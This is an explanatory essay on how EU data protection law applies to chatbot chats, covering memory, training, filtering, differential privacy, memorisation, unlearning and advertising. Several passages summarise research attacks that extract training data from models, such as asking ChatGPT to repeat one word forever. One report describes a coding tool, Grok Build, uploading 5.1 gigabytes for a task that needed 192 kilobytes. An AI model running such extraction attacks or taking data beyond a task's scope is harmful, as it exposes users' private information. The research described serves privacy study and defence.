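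An area like this would be a good place to ask for explicit consent, because people enter it knowing that they are about to discuss their health. But OpenAI excluded users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, where local rules require additional compliance measures, as Axios reported in *OpenAI's ChatGPT Health tools spark safety debate* (2026). A health area would solve only part of the problem, because the question about breakfast before dawn also reveals religion and sexual orientation, and people who mention an illness while asking for a recipe may not think of it as a health question.

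The strict separation is no longer the default. OpenAI opened the feature to users across the United States in July, with *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), and users can now connect their records in a Health tab and ask about them anywhere in ChatGPT. Under OpenAI's *Health Privacy Notice* (2026), updated in November, the company does not use the synced records themselves for training or ad targeting. But conversations that refer to them can create memories for later chats, and OpenAI may train on those conversations, depending on the user's settings. Chats from the earlier version stay separate in their own project, but users who want similar separation for new chats have to set up a project with its own memory.

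### Memory

The practical argument is strongest while the chatbot is composing its answer. It is much weaker once the man has his breakfast plan and the company keeps "User has diabetes and fasts for Ramadan" for later chats. He asked for a meal, and he may not know the entry exists, since ChatGPT saves most entries without the user asking.

Even the contract basis is less secure for memory. ChatGPT still answers questions when a user turns memory off, which suggests that memory is useful but not essential. Replika's users might consider it essential, since they use the product as a companion. Luka told the Garante that it kept chat data long enough to recall information and give users uninterrupted conversations. That may describe the product fairly, but it doesn't specify how long Luka will keep, for example, a user's confession about their marriage. The Garante found that Luka's privacy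 policy still gave no storage periods in 2024.

Under Article 9, storing a sensitive fact counts as processing, as reading it does, so the company needs an exception for as long as it keeps the memory entry. The ICO's approach would require an early review of whether to keep the entry. Chat histories have a similar problem, though users can see their old chats in a list and often want to return to them. A memory entry is easier to overlook, and it can affect an answer on a different subject months later.

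A provider could reduce the problem by asking before it saves anything sensitive. If the chatbot asked "Shall I remember that you have diabetes, so that I can take it into account in later chats?", a typed "yes, remember my diabetes" would come much closer to explicit consent than the original message did, because the user would be expressly agreeing to one named use of one named fact. The man could give that answer for his own diabetes, but not for his husband's fast.

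## May the same message be used to train a model?

The man with diabetes gets his meal plan within seconds, and the company does not need to train a model on his message to provide it. If the company later does so, the training changes the model for everyone who uses it. Training is therefore a separate purpose and needs its own legal basis.

In April 2023 the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, told OpenAI to stop treating its contract with users as the legal basis for training (Chiara, *Italian DPA Fines OpenAI for GDPR Non-Compliance*, 2025). OpenAI now relies on legitimate interest.

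### Purpose limitation

A company may collect data for several purposes if it specifies each one when it collects the data. OpenAI's current privacy policy lists training as a purpose. An earlier version referred to improving the service, and the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, objected that users could hardly tell from such a general phrase that their chats would be used to train generative AI.

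If a company decides only later to train on stored chats, it has to check that the new purpose is compatible with the old one. Article 6(4) of the GDPR lists five factors:

- the link between the two purposes
- the context in which the company collected the data
- the nature of the data, especially whether they include special category data
- the possible consequences for the people concerned
- safeguards such as encryption or pseudonymisation, which replaces names and other identifiers with codes

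Suppose the man wrote his message while the company was keeping chats only to provide the service. Training is somewhat linked to that purpose, because a better model gives better answers. But he was writing privately to get a meal plan, and the message contains special category data. Training on one message is unlikely to hurt him, and removing his name and account number first would make harm even less likely. His question about breakfast still probably fails this test unless the company removes the sensitive details, though a question about spreadsheet formulas could well pass.

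### The three steps of legitimate interest

The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (December 2024), which the Irish data protection authority requested, explains how legitimate interest applies to AI models. It is addressed to national authorities, which decide individual cases.

A company first needs an interest that is lawful, clearly described and real, not speculative. Chatbot companies can easily meet this requirement, since one of the EDPB's examples of such an interest is developing a conversational agent to assist users.

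Training on the data must also be necessary, which means that it must serve that interest and that no less intrusive method would serve it equally well. If a model trained without personal data would work as well, using personal data is unnecessary. A company can fairly say that real chats show what people ask and where the answers fail, which invented chats may not. That justifies using some chats, but not necessarily this one with every detail intact. For example, a model can learn to plan pre-dawn meals for people with diabetes without the detail that this user has a husband.

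The EDPB adds that a company in direct contact with people may have less intrusive options. It cites a 2024 CJEU case about the Dutch tennis federation, which had sold its members' details to sponsors. The Court said the federation could have asked its members first. A chatbot company could just as easily ask its users before training on their messages.

The last step is to balance the company's interest against the interests and rights of the people in the data. The balance depends on how private the data are, how the company uses them, what harm could follow and what people can reasonably expect. The EDPB says a passage in a privacy policy doesn't by itself create such an expectation. It also notes that in *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* the CJEU doubted whether "product improvement" could outweigh users' interests. But that case concerned tracking across other websites, which people had less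 reason to expect than training on what they type into a chatbot.

Safeguards can tip the balance in the company's favour if they go beyond what the law already requires. The EDPB suggests, for example, replacing names with fake ones, leaving time between collection and training, and offering an unconditional opt-out before training starts. Such an opt-out goes further than the GDPR's ordinary right to object, which requires people to give reasons relating to their own situation and lets the company refuse on compelling grounds. ChatGPT's training switch works as an unconditional opt-out if the user finds it before training starts.

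The man's husband has no setting to opt out of training, and he may not know that the chat exists. In the EDPB's terms, the facts about him are third-party data, because the company got them from someone else. A company with a clear notice, an early opt-out and a way of removing identifiers has a reasonable case for training on most chats, but its case for training on this message is much weaker.

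### Why passing the test is not enough

Even a company that passed all three steps could break the law by training on this message, because Article 9(2) has no exception for legitimate interest. The EDPB says its opinion does not analyse special category data. The opinion only restates the prohibition and the CJEU's rule on mixed data sets.

The training switch doesn't provide explicit consent either, since leaving a setting on isn't an express statement. If the man had used an opening screen to let the company use his health details to answer him, his consent would cover only that use.

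The GDPR does not apply to truly anonymous text, so a company might reply that it separates chats from users' accounts before training. This is a good argument for a short message like the man's, because a stranger who found it among a million others could not tell who wrote it. But separating the text from the account is itself a use of special category data, so on a strict reading the company needs an exception for that step too. Long conversations are much easier to trace, because a job, a town and a child's school may together identify one person.

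### The search engine argument

Companies that train on web pages face the same prohibition and cannot ask everyone who appears on the internet for consent. In *Using special categories of data for training LLMs*, Moerel and Storm propose a way around the prohibition, based on a case about search engines. Both work for the law firm Morrison Foerster, and Moerel is also a professor at Tilburg University.

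In *GC and Others* (CJEU, 2019), four people asked Google to remove links from the results of searches for their names. Some of the linked pages contained sensitive information. If Article 9 had applied in full, Google would have had to check every page before linking to it, which the Advocate General considered "neither possible nor desirable". The Court held that Article 9's prohibition applies to search engines, but only within their "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". Google therefore had to examine a link once the person concerned asked it to. It could keep the link if this was strictly necessary for the public's freedom of information.

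Moerel and Storm argue that the same should apply to developers of language models. They reason that other people published the sensitive information first, and that the developer is responsible for what its model then reveals. A developer would handle requests to block or delete information, but would not have to find an exception for every sensitive fact in advance.

The EDPB accepted part of this argument in July 2026 in its *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI*, a draft for public consultation that covers the automated collection of web pages for training. The draft allows developers to invoke *GC and Others* only for "incidental and residual" sensitive data, meaning data that a company does not intend to process but ends up processing despite its precautions. The company must show case by case that its activity is relevantly similar to a search engine's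 and that it cannot readily tell which sensitive data it is collecting.

The company must also take precautions at every stage. Before collecting data, it must set precise criteria, filter out special category data and exclude some kinds of website. Afterwards, it must delete any sensitive data as soon as it finds them, or when someone makes a plausible request. It must test whether outsiders can extract such data from the model, and filter and monitor the model's output. It must also be able to prove that these measures work.

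That is a far heavier burden than Google's, and heavier than the one Moerel and Storm proposed. The difference is defensible because a search engine has to index a page before anyone can find it there, whereas a developer can leave a forum for people with HIV out of its training data and still build a useful model.

### From web pages to private chats

The guidelines expressly leave out data that an organisation already holds, so they do not settle whether a chatbot company can use the same reasoning for its own chats. Applying the EDPB's four conditions anyway suggests that it would struggle:

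| Condition | Scraped web pages | The provider's own chats |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant similarity to a search engine | Arguable, since others published the pages | Weak, since nobody published the chats |
| Only incidental and residual sensitive data | Possible with good filters | Doubtful if the service invites health questions |
| Difficulty of telling which data are sensitive | High before collection | High before the message arrives, lower before training |
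| Measures to prevent dissemination | Required | Possible in the same way |

The second condition leaves some room for argument. A company that welcomes health questions could say that it wants the details for its answers but not for training, and that it filters them out before training. On that argument, any details the filters miss would be residual for training purposes.

The first condition is harder to get around. The Court relaxed Google's duties partly because the public has an interest in finding published information, but it has no such interest in what a private person eats before dawn. Moerel and Storm's argument relies heavily on public figures, and they question whether developers have a legitimate interest in including any personal data of private people in a model's output.

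The practical reason for relaxing the rule is also weaker. Search engines could not have operated under a full prohibition, but chatbots can operate without training on sensitive chats. According to Chiara, OpenAI told the Garante that 99% of its pre-training data, the text used in the first and largest stage of training, came from public sources and the rest from licensed ones. Chats may still be valuable for later improvements in quality, but the service does not depend on them. A chatbot company can also ask its users for explicit consent, which a scraper cannot do. If its duties depend on its powers and capabilities, they should be stricter than a scraper's.

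A German court has nevertheless applied *GC and Others* to a company's own platform. In May 2025, the consumer association of North Rhine-Westphalia asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne to stop Meta from training AI on public posts by adult users of Facebook and Instagram. The court refused. It accepted legitimate interest as the legal basis, noting that users could object or make their posts private. For sensitive facts users had posted about themselves, it relied on the exception for data people have manifestly made public. For facts about other people, it drew on *GC and Others* to hold that the prohibition takes effect only when the person concerned asks for the data to be removed.

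On that approach, the man's husband would have to complain before Article 9 protected him. But the Cologne court was ruling in urgent proceedings after a summary examination, and it did not refer the question to the CJEU. The case also concerned public posts. The husband could at least come across a public post about himself, while he has no way of finding a private chat. The ruling weakens the idea that *GC and Others* covers only pages collected from elsewhere, but gives little support for extending that judgment to private conversations.

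### The Italian case against OpenAI

The Garante began investigating OpenAI after a bug in March 2023 showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's chats. Its November 2024 decision included findings on training. As Chiara explains, OpenAI could not prove that it had identified a legal basis for training by 30 November 2022, the day ChatGPT launched. OpenAI submitted an assessment of its legitimate interests but could not show that it had made it by then.

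The Garante did not decide whether legitimate interest was a valid basis and passed that question to the Irish authority. None of its charges concerned Article 9.

The Tribunale Ordinario di Roma (2026) annulled the decision in March 2026 because it found that the Garante had lost the power to make it. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", the authority in the country of a company's main or only EU establishment leads cases that affect several member states. The Irish authority had recognised OpenAI's establishment in Dublin on 15 February 2024, almost nine months before the Italian decision. The Garante argued that it could still punish breaches that had ended by then. The court disagreed and held that the whole case should have moved to Ireland. It did not examine OpenAI's other objections, including those about the company's legal basis for training.

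Christakis and Monga (2026), in *Establish, Then Escape?*, criticise the judgment for leaving a gap in enforcement. They doubt that the Irish authority can punish conduct that ended before OpenAI had an establishment in Ireland. If they are right, perhaps no authority can act on completed breaches from ChatGPT's launch period. They suggest the CJEU may need to settle the question.

The case is poor evidence for either side of the argument about training. The Garante fined OpenAI for failing to document and explain its legal basis, and the court annulled the fine over the question of who may impose such a fine.

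### If the training was unlawful

A company found to have trained a model unlawfully may still be able to use it. The EDPB explains in Opinion 28/2024 that an authority can fine the company, order it to delete some or all of the training data, or even order it to delete the model. The measure must be proportionate.

Much then depends on whether the model still contains personal data. The EDPB rejects the claim that every trained model is anonymous, though companies sometimes argue that a model is only a set of numbers. A model may memorise training text, meaning that it retains the text in its parameters. The EDPB considers a model anonymous only if there is an insignificant chance that someone could obtain personal data from it, deliberately or by accident, about the people in the training data.

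If the model is not anonymous, the original breach can also make its later use unlawful. The EDPB expects another company that deploys the model to check how the developer obtained the data. If the model is anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to running it, and the earlier breach should not affect its use. The EDPB was discussing training without a valid legal basis, but the same reasoning would presumably apply to training without an Article 9 exception.

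A company that unlawfully trained on the man's message might therefore be able to keep its model if nobody could recover facts about him from it. This gives companies a good reason to prevent memorisation. It also means a company could profit from unlawful training for years and risk only a fine.

### The Digital Omnibus

The European Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal of November 2025 would amend the GDPR to state expressly that companies may rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI. It would also add an exception to Article 9(2) for special category data that remain in AI training data or models despite efforts to keep them out.

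To use the exception, a company would have to take measures to avoid collecting such data and to remove any it found. If removal took disproportionate effort, it would instead have to prevent the data from influencing the model's output or reaching other people. This is close to the EDPB's approach to scraping, but the proposed exception is not limited to scraped data. A chatbot company that filtered its chats before training could plausibly use the exception for details its filters missed, but a company that knowingly trained on health chats could not.

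A leaked draft went further and would have narrowed most of Article 9(1) to data that directly reveal a sensitive trait of a specific person. The man's diabetes would still have counted as sensitive, but his sexual orientation and religion, which readers have to infer, might not have. This would have undone much of the CJEU's decision in *OT*. The Commission left this change out of the published proposal.

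None of these changes to the GDPR is law yet. The Council of the EU announced on 21 October that the member states had agreed on a negotiating position (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). The Council's position would let companies train on personal data on the basis of legitimate interest, with a right to object. Companies often rely on this basis already, but as Cornelißen notes in *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), this is legally contested. The new article would settle the question.

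The Council also rejected the Commission's proposal to narrow the definition of personal data so that some pseudonymised data would fall outside the GDPR. The Council would keep the current definition and add rules on pseudonymisation. A company that only replaced the man's name with a code therefore could not assume that the GDPR no longer applied to his chats.

The privacy campaign group noyb (2026) says the Council's position creates "massive loopholes for AI". The European Parliament expects to adopt its own position in February 2027, and its political groups were still far apart in early October, as Ströbele Romero reported in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (2026). Parliament and the Council must then agree on a final text.

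The part of the Omnibus that amends the AI Act, the EU's separate law on AI systems, has been in force since July 2026 and postpones deadlines under that Act. The AI Act also allows the use of special category data to detect and correct bias in high-risk AI systems, but this does not cover training a general chatbot on people's everyday questions.

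## How do companies keep sensitive details out of training, and does it work?

While European lawmakers negotiate, what happens to the man's message about diabetes and Ramadan depends largely on an account setting and the filters the company runs before training.

### What the policies allow

Until autumn 2025, Anthropic trained Claude on consumers' chats only if they had opted in. In *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), the company gave existing users until 8 October to choose whether it could train on their chats, after which they had to choose before they could keep using Claude. For users who allowed training, it also extended how long it kept chats from 30 days to five years. Anthropic presented the change to its training policy as a new choice for users, while Open Terms Archive, in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, called it a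 move from opt-in to opt-out.

The change brought Anthropic into line with its competitors. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) analysed 28 policies, FAQs and notices from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, mostly as they stood in May 2025. It concluded that all six companies appeared to train on consumer chats by default. The evidence on Amazon is thinner, because its written policies didn't mention AI training and the researchers relied on a notice in the chatbot's interface. Business customers' chats were usually excluded by default. The Stanford researchers also found that companies scattered important details across several documents, and they had to read six for OpenAI alone.

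The table below relies mainly on the companies' own pages: OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, Meta's training data summary, Microsoft's Copilot FAQ and a 2025 consumer FAQ from xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok. The xAI row may be out of date, because ConductAtlas' *User content used for model training* lists a newer xAI privacy policy dated 11 October 2026.

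| Company and date | Trains on chats by default? | How to refuse | How long it keeps chats | Do people read some chats? | Sensitive content left out of training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2026) | Yes | Training switch, privacy portal or Temporary Chat | Until deletion, then up to 30 days, with exceptions | Yes | "Steps to reduce" personal information; synced health records excluded |
| Anthropic (2025 terms) | Yes, unless the user declines | Privacy settings or Incognito chat | Up to 5 years for training; 30-day period if the user declines | Safety review of flagged chats | Filters or obfuscates "sensitive data" |
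| Google (May 2026) | Yes, while "Keep Activity" is on | Turn off "Keep Activity" or use temporary chats | 18 months by default; reviewed chats up to 3 years | Yes, including contractors | No exclusion stated |
| Meta (undated) | Yes | No clear route for chats | As long as Meta needs them | Yes, including contractors | De-identifies "certain data" |
| Microsoft (undated) | Yes, with exceptions for some countries and for minors | Privacy settings | 18 months by default | Yes, with no opt-out | Removes identifiers and "sensitive personal data" |
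| xAI (May 2025) | Not stated outright | "Improve the model" switch or Private Chat | Until deletion, then up to 30 days, with exceptions | Yes, authorised staff | No exclusion of chats stated |

The entries on Meta's opt-out and retention come from King and colleagues' reading of its policies. In *Making AI Work Harder for Europeans* (2025), Meta announced that it would train on EU users' conversations with Meta AI, but the right to object that it described concerned their public data. Users had some control through deleting chats, because Meta promised not to use deleted content for future training, according to Axios' *Meta's AI feasts on user data* (2024).

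When a user turns training off, OpenAI, Microsoft and xAI exclude only later conversations, while Anthropic also leaves earlier ones out of future training. If the man has opted out but clicks "thumbs up" on his meal plan, OpenAI may still train on the entire conversation, including his diagnosis. Anthropic has a similar rule, and Google collects up to 24 hours of recent chats with the feedback. Anthropic may also use flagged chats to train its safety models, according to *Is my data used for model training?*.

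Policies also change quickly. King and colleagues recorded that Microsoft didn't train on the contents of uploaded files, but Microsoft now lists uploaded files and images as training data in its FAQ.

In July 2026, OpenAI promised not to train its foundation models on medical records connected to its health feature, or on conversations that used them, whatever the user's training setting. By 19 November, OpenAI had narrowed the promise to cover only the synced records, so the training setting now determines whether it can train on the conversations. A user who connected their records in August because of the original promise would have to notice the change and adjust that setting to get the same protection.

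Even the stricter version covered only part of what people disclose about their health. Early users with access to the separate health area had over 70% of their health-related conversations elsewhere in ChatGPT. OpenAI gives the example of someone who mentions a dietary restriction while planning meals, which is almost exactly what the man with diabetes did.

### Human readers

Anyone who reviews a chat sees its details, whether or not a model learns them. Google disconnects chats from the user's account before sending them to outside reviewers, but warns users not to enter anything confidential that they wouldn't want a reviewer to see.

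Four Meta contractors told Business Insider that they repeatedly saw names, phone numbers and email addresses in Meta AI chats, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Contractors at Meta Could See Users’ Personal Data, Including Selfies*. Users had typed some of this information themselves, but the contractors said Meta had placed other details alongside the chats. A Meta spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the company limits what personal information contractors see and instructs them how to handle it.

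These accounts come from a handful of workers, so they don't establish how often reviewers see identifying details. They do show that some reviewers can see enough to identify a user even when company policy is to limit their access.

### Removing identifiers

An identifier filter searches text for details that point to a particular person. Simple patterns catch email addresses, phone numbers and card numbers, which have a predictable form. Names and street addresses are less regular, so companies typically use a trained classifier to find them. The filter deletes each detail or replaces it with a label such as NAME. The company can also unlink the chat from the user's account, which Anthropic does automatically, according to its *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?*.

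Suppose a different user writes: "I'm Yusuf Demir, yusuf@example.com. Why does my spreadsheet formula return an error?" The filter would remove his name and email address and leave a harmless question about a spreadsheet.

An identifier filter leaves the man's message unchanged: "I'm a man with newly diagnosed diabetes. My husband and I are fasting for Ramadan. What should we eat before dawn?" It has no name, number or address to remove, so his illness, his likely religion and his marriage all remain. The filter can therefore remove much less from an intimate message like this than from a trivial one full of names and addresses.

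Removing identifiers still helps, because a reviewer who doesn't know whose chat it is can do much less with it. But King and colleagues point out that the surrounding conversation can reveal far more than an isolated fact, such as how someone got HIV as well as that they have it. A long conversation can also identify its author without a name.

Microsoft goes further and says it also removes "sensitive personal data". Elsewhere in its FAQ, it gives religion, sexual orientation and health status as examples. A filter that removed all three might leave "I'm a man. What should we eat before dawn?" Even that hints at a fast, and the model could no longer learn anything from the message about feeding people with diabetes. Microsoft does not explain how its filter handles such cases, and in the same FAQ it advises users not to provide sensitive details they wouldn't want it to use.

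### Dropping and summarising conversations

A company can drop whole conversations instead of rewriting the sensitive messages in them. A classifier labels each conversation by subject, and the company discards those about health, religion, politics or sex. This would keep the man's message out of training unless the classifier labelled it as only a recipe request.

If a classifier caught 95% of the roughly 34,000 sensitive messages expected in a million, it would still miss 1,700. If it also wrongly flagged 2% of the rest, the company would lose about 19,000 harmless messages. These error rates are illustrative, since the companies' training pages don't give any. King told ABC News, in *AI chatbots and privacy* (2026), that outsiders don't know what companies remove or how they clean the data.

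Companies also have a reason to keep health chats in their training data. OpenAI says it may train on conversations that refer to connected records in order to make ChatGPT "a more capable health assistant". A model needs some examples of health questions to answer them well, but those examples don't have to come from real users.

Aggregation is one way to get those examples. Clio, a research tool Anthropic published in 2024, has a model summarise each conversation without private details, then groups similar summaries and discards groups that are too small. A company could learn this way that many people with diabetes ask about Ramadan meals, then write new questions and answers on the subject. The husband's details would probably be lost because few users share that combination.

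Anthropic says that it filters training chats with tools "derived from" its work on privacy-preserving analysis, but this doesn't mean that it trains only on summaries of those chats. Summaries show what people ask about, but they lose the wording and mistakes that make real chats valuable for training. A company that trained only on summaries would have to spend money to replace those details.

### Differential privacy

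Filters can remove only the sensitive details they recognise. Differential privacy limits how much any one piece of training data can affect the finished model, so it doesn't depend on recognising which details are sensitive.

Take two training sets, D and D′, that are identical except that only one includes the man's message. A training procedure M is differentially private if, for every set S of possible resulting models:

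Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The same must hold with D and D′ swapped. ε (epsilon) limits how far the two probabilities may differ, and δ (delta) allows a tiny chance of exceeding that limit. If ε is small, the company would have been almost as likely to get the same model had it trained without the message.

In practice, the training program calculates how each example would adjust the model's parameters and caps the size of that adjustment. It then adds up the adjustments from a batch of examples and adds random noise before updating the model. The cap keeps an unusual message from having an outsized effect, and the noise hides the effect it still has.

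Training with differential privacy reduces a model's quality. Google used it to train VaultGemma (2025), a one-billion-parameter language model, from scratch with an ε of 2. Google found no detectable memorisation in its tests, but the model performed only about as well as ordinary models from five years earlier.

An ε of 2 permits a factor of e², or about 7.4. Ignoring δ, someone who thought there was a 50% chance that the man's message was in the data could become at most about 88% sure by studying the model. This is a theoretical limit, and real attackers usually learn much less.

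The guarantee also depends on what counts as one piece of data. Google protected sequences of 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 words. If the man's details appeared in ten sequences, the combined ε would be 20 and the permitted factor about 485 million, which is too large to be a useful guarantee. A chatbot company would have to treat everything a user writes as one piece of data, which requires more noise or much more data. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft don't mention differential privacy in their explanations of how they train on chats.

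### What models memorise

Anthropic says that models "do not store text like a database". Microsoft says it trains its models to learn how language works in general, rather than to "memorize specific conversations". Both companies describe the purpose of training correctly, but models can still memorise some of their training text.

Researchers can measure this by planting a secret. In *The Secret Sharer* (2019), Carlini, Liu and colleagues inserted invented secrets, which they called canaries, into training text. Suppose the canary is a six-digit door code. After training, the researchers rank all million possible codes by how probable the model finds them. The canary's exposure is:

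log₂(number of possible codes) − log₂(rank of the canary)

The true code's exposure is about 20 if the model ranks it first, and 1 if the model ranks it in the middle, where a code it hadn't seen would fall on average. The researchers also extracted real credit card and social security numbers from a model trained on emails from the energy company Enron.

Researchers can also try to make a finished model reproduce its training data. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues did this with ChatGPT in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023). They asked it to repeat a single word forever, and after a while it began to produce other text. For about $200, they extracted more than 10,000 distinct passages that matched text on the web, and some of these passages contained personal contact details. OpenAI has since restricted this technique. The passages came from web pages,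 so the experiment doesn't show whether ChatGPT had also memorised users' chats.

Chats are more likely to enter training at a later stage, when a company adjusts an already trained model to give better answers. Barbero, Gu and colleagues studied this stage in *Extracting Alignment Data in Open Models* (2025). They gave open models little more than the marker that opens a user's turn, and the models often produced prompts very similar to those in their later-stage training data. Some resembled prompts used in reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers and does not directly teach a model to repeat the questions.

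The researchers conservatively estimate that the usual tests, which compare wording, would have undercounted the extractable data by a factor of ten, because many outputs had the same content in slightly different words. This matters for sensitive data because a paraphrase such as "my husband and I are diabetic and keeping the Ramadan fast" reveals nearly everything the original message did. The experiment used published training sets with many maths problems and standard instructions, so it is strong evidence that models retain this kind of data but only indirect evidence that they retain private chats.

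### One chat among millions

Companies could reasonably argue that one chat among millions has a negligible effect on a model, and most of the evidence supports this for the man's message.

Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel found in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* (2022) that models generated a sequence that occurred ten times in the training data about 1,000 times as often as one that occurred once. The man sent his message only once, and companies can also remove duplicates before training.

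It is hard even to tell whether a particular text was in the training data. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues tested powerful methods for doing this, called membership inference attacks, in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025). Under practical conditions, the attacks scored below 0.7 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Even if a model did reproduce the man's message word for word, a stranger wouldn't know who had written it.

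The argument is weaker for users who repeat themselves, because repetition makes memorisation more likely. Someone might discuss the same illness every week and paste the same clinic letter, which may contain their name, into ten conversations. Removing exact duplicates won't help much if the surrounding text differs each time.

A small risk per person can also affect many people. OpenAI reported in July that more than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT health questions. If a model eventually revealed a recognisable detail about one in a million of them, that would be 300 people. Nobody outside the companies can say whether the true rate is higher or lower, because checking what a model reproduces requires access to the private training chats.

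The argument also covers only what the model might reveal, not what reviewers read or what is in the copies of chats that companies keep for training, in Anthropic's case for up to five years. A thief who stole those copies would have the message itself, without needing to extract it from a model. For a single short message, I expect human access and stored copies to be a larger risk than the model.

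### Deletion and unlearning

If the man deletes his chat before the company trains on it, the company can leave it out. After training, deleting the chat removes only the stored text. Training on his message and the other examples in its batch has slightly changed many of the model's parameters, and later examples have changed them again. No part of the model contains his message alone, so the company can't simply erase it.

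Anthropic tells users that it will not use a deleted chat for future training, but that the data will stay in training runs already under way and in finished models. Google keeps chats that human reviewers have read, even after users delete them.

In July 2026, Elon Musk promised that xAI, by then called SpaceXAI, would delete all user data uploaded up to that point, according to Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026). In one test, the company's coding tool Grok Build had uploaded 5.1 gigabytes of data for a task that needed 192 kilobytes. The company can delete files from its servers, but that would not undo any training that had already used them.

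The reliable way to remove a chat's effect is to retrain the model without it, but that takes far too much computing to do for every deletion request. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues proposed a method that requires less retraining in *Machine Unlearning* (2021). A company would split its data among several models and combine their answers, so it would need to retrain only the model that had used the deleted data. But each model learns from less data, which makes the method unattractive for large chatbots.

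Most research on language models therefore looks for approximate methods, which adjust a finished model so that it behaves as if it had never seen the data. Maini, Feng and colleagues built a test called *TOFU* (2024) from biographies of 200 fictional authors, so they knew exactly what a model had learned about these authors. None of the basic methods they tried made a model effectively forget a chosen group of authors and still work normally otherwise.

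Later methods did better on such tests, but some left the knowledge in the model, where a small change to the parameters could bring it back. Zhang, Wang and colleagues stored the parameters of supposedly cleaned models less precisely, a routine way of making models cheaper to run. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2025), they report that models cleaned with methods designed to preserve their usefulness retained on average 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to forget. After the compression, they retained 83%.

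Approximate unlearning can therefore make a model less likely to repeat something, which is worth doing if the model has begun to reveal a person's phone number. But it cannot yet give the man good reason to believe that his message has no remaining effect. In practice, he benefits more when the company retires the model and trains a new one without his chat, as long as the new model does not start from the old one's parameters or learn from its answers.

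De-identification can also make it harder to leave out or unlearn the man's message, because the company has to find the message and may already have cut its link to his account. OpenAI and xAI make exceptions to their 30-day deletion periods for chats they have de-identified and separated from the account. Anthropic also de-links chats, but it promises to keep deleted ones out of future training, so it presumably retains some way to match the de-linked copies to the deleted chats. If it does, the copies are not fully anonymous.

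## What does European law forbid in advertising based on chats?

Whether a user can keep a message out of training depends largely on the company's settings. The user has stronger legal protection against its use in advertising, because several EU rules apply to ads but not to training. Some of these rules apply even if the user has agreed to the ads.

ChatGPT began showing ads in most of Europe in summer 2026. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026) announced on 18 August that ads would reach 31 countries the following week, on the Free and Go plans. PPC Land's *ChatGPT Free and Go users in Europe face ads* (2026) reports that OpenAI started with generic ads and said it would ask users to opt in before personalising them.

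### The right to object

Under Article 21 of the GDPR, anyone can require a company to stop using their data for direct marketing, including related profiling. The company can't demand reasons or refuse on compelling grounds, though it can do both when someone objects to training.

The draft of the EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2025) treats targeted ads, meaning commercial messages shown directly and individually to a user, as "direct marketing". It cites a 2021 CJEU case about ads that appeared among the emails in free inboxes. The Court said it made no difference whether the advertiser had chosen the recipient or reached them at random.

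On that reading, even a generic ad below the man's meal plan is direct marketing. If he objected, OpenAI would have to stop using his current chat to choose ads, though it could still show him ads chosen without his data. OpenAI offers a free plan with no ads but lower message limits. Moving him to it would be a doubtful way to honour his objection, since the GDPR's preamble says people can object free of charge.

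Where a company relies on a user's consent for advertising, the user can withdraw it at any time, and withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it.

### Schrems v Meta

Maximilian Schrems, the Austrian lawyer who founded noyb, regularly received Facebook ads and event invitations aimed at gay people, although he had not stated his sexual orientation on his profile. Meta could infer his interests from data it had collected about his activity on Facebook and on other companies' websites and apps. He sued, and Austria's Supreme Court referred questions to the CJEU, which ruled in *Schrems v Meta* (2024).

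The Court held that Meta could not target advertising by combining and analysing all the personal data it had obtained, without any time limit or distinction between types of data. It based this on data minimisation, the GDPR principle that a company may process only the data it needs for its purpose. The principle applies whatever the legal basis, so users cannot waive it by consenting. The Court did not set a maximum period, which makes the limit hard to apply in less extreme cases.

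The ruling matters for chatbots because personalised ads could combine many kinds of data, including past chats and the purchase data that OpenAI may receive from advertisers. Even if the man agreed to such ads, OpenAI would have to decide how far back to look in his data, and whether to use a chat about diabetes on the same terms as one about printer ink.

The case also concerned a panel discussion in Vienna in 2019, where Schrems mentioned that he was gay while criticising Facebook's use of personal data. The event was open to the public and streamed. The CJEU accepted that he might have "manifestly made public" his sexual orientation, which would satisfy one of the Article 9(2) exceptions for that fact. But the remark did not allow Meta to process other data about his sexual orientation, such as data from partner websites and apps, to personalise his ads.

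By the same reasoning, if the man posted a screenshot of his question on a public forum, OpenAI could not treat the post as permission to search his other chats for signs of illness and sell ads based on what it found.

### The ban in the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the EU's law on online intermediaries, such as hosting services, social networks and search engines. Article 26(3) prohibits online platforms from showing users ads based on profiling that uses special category data. A separate article protects children from ads based on any profiling that uses their personal data.

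Consent cannot lift the ban in Article 26(3). The final version of the EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), adopted in September, confirms that the ban applies even if the platform has a valid legal basis and an Article 9(2) exception. According to the earlier draft, it also applies whether the platform or another company did the profiling. The draft's example is a company that infers people's religion from their visits to places of worship or their purchases of specific foods, then uses this to predict what they will buy.

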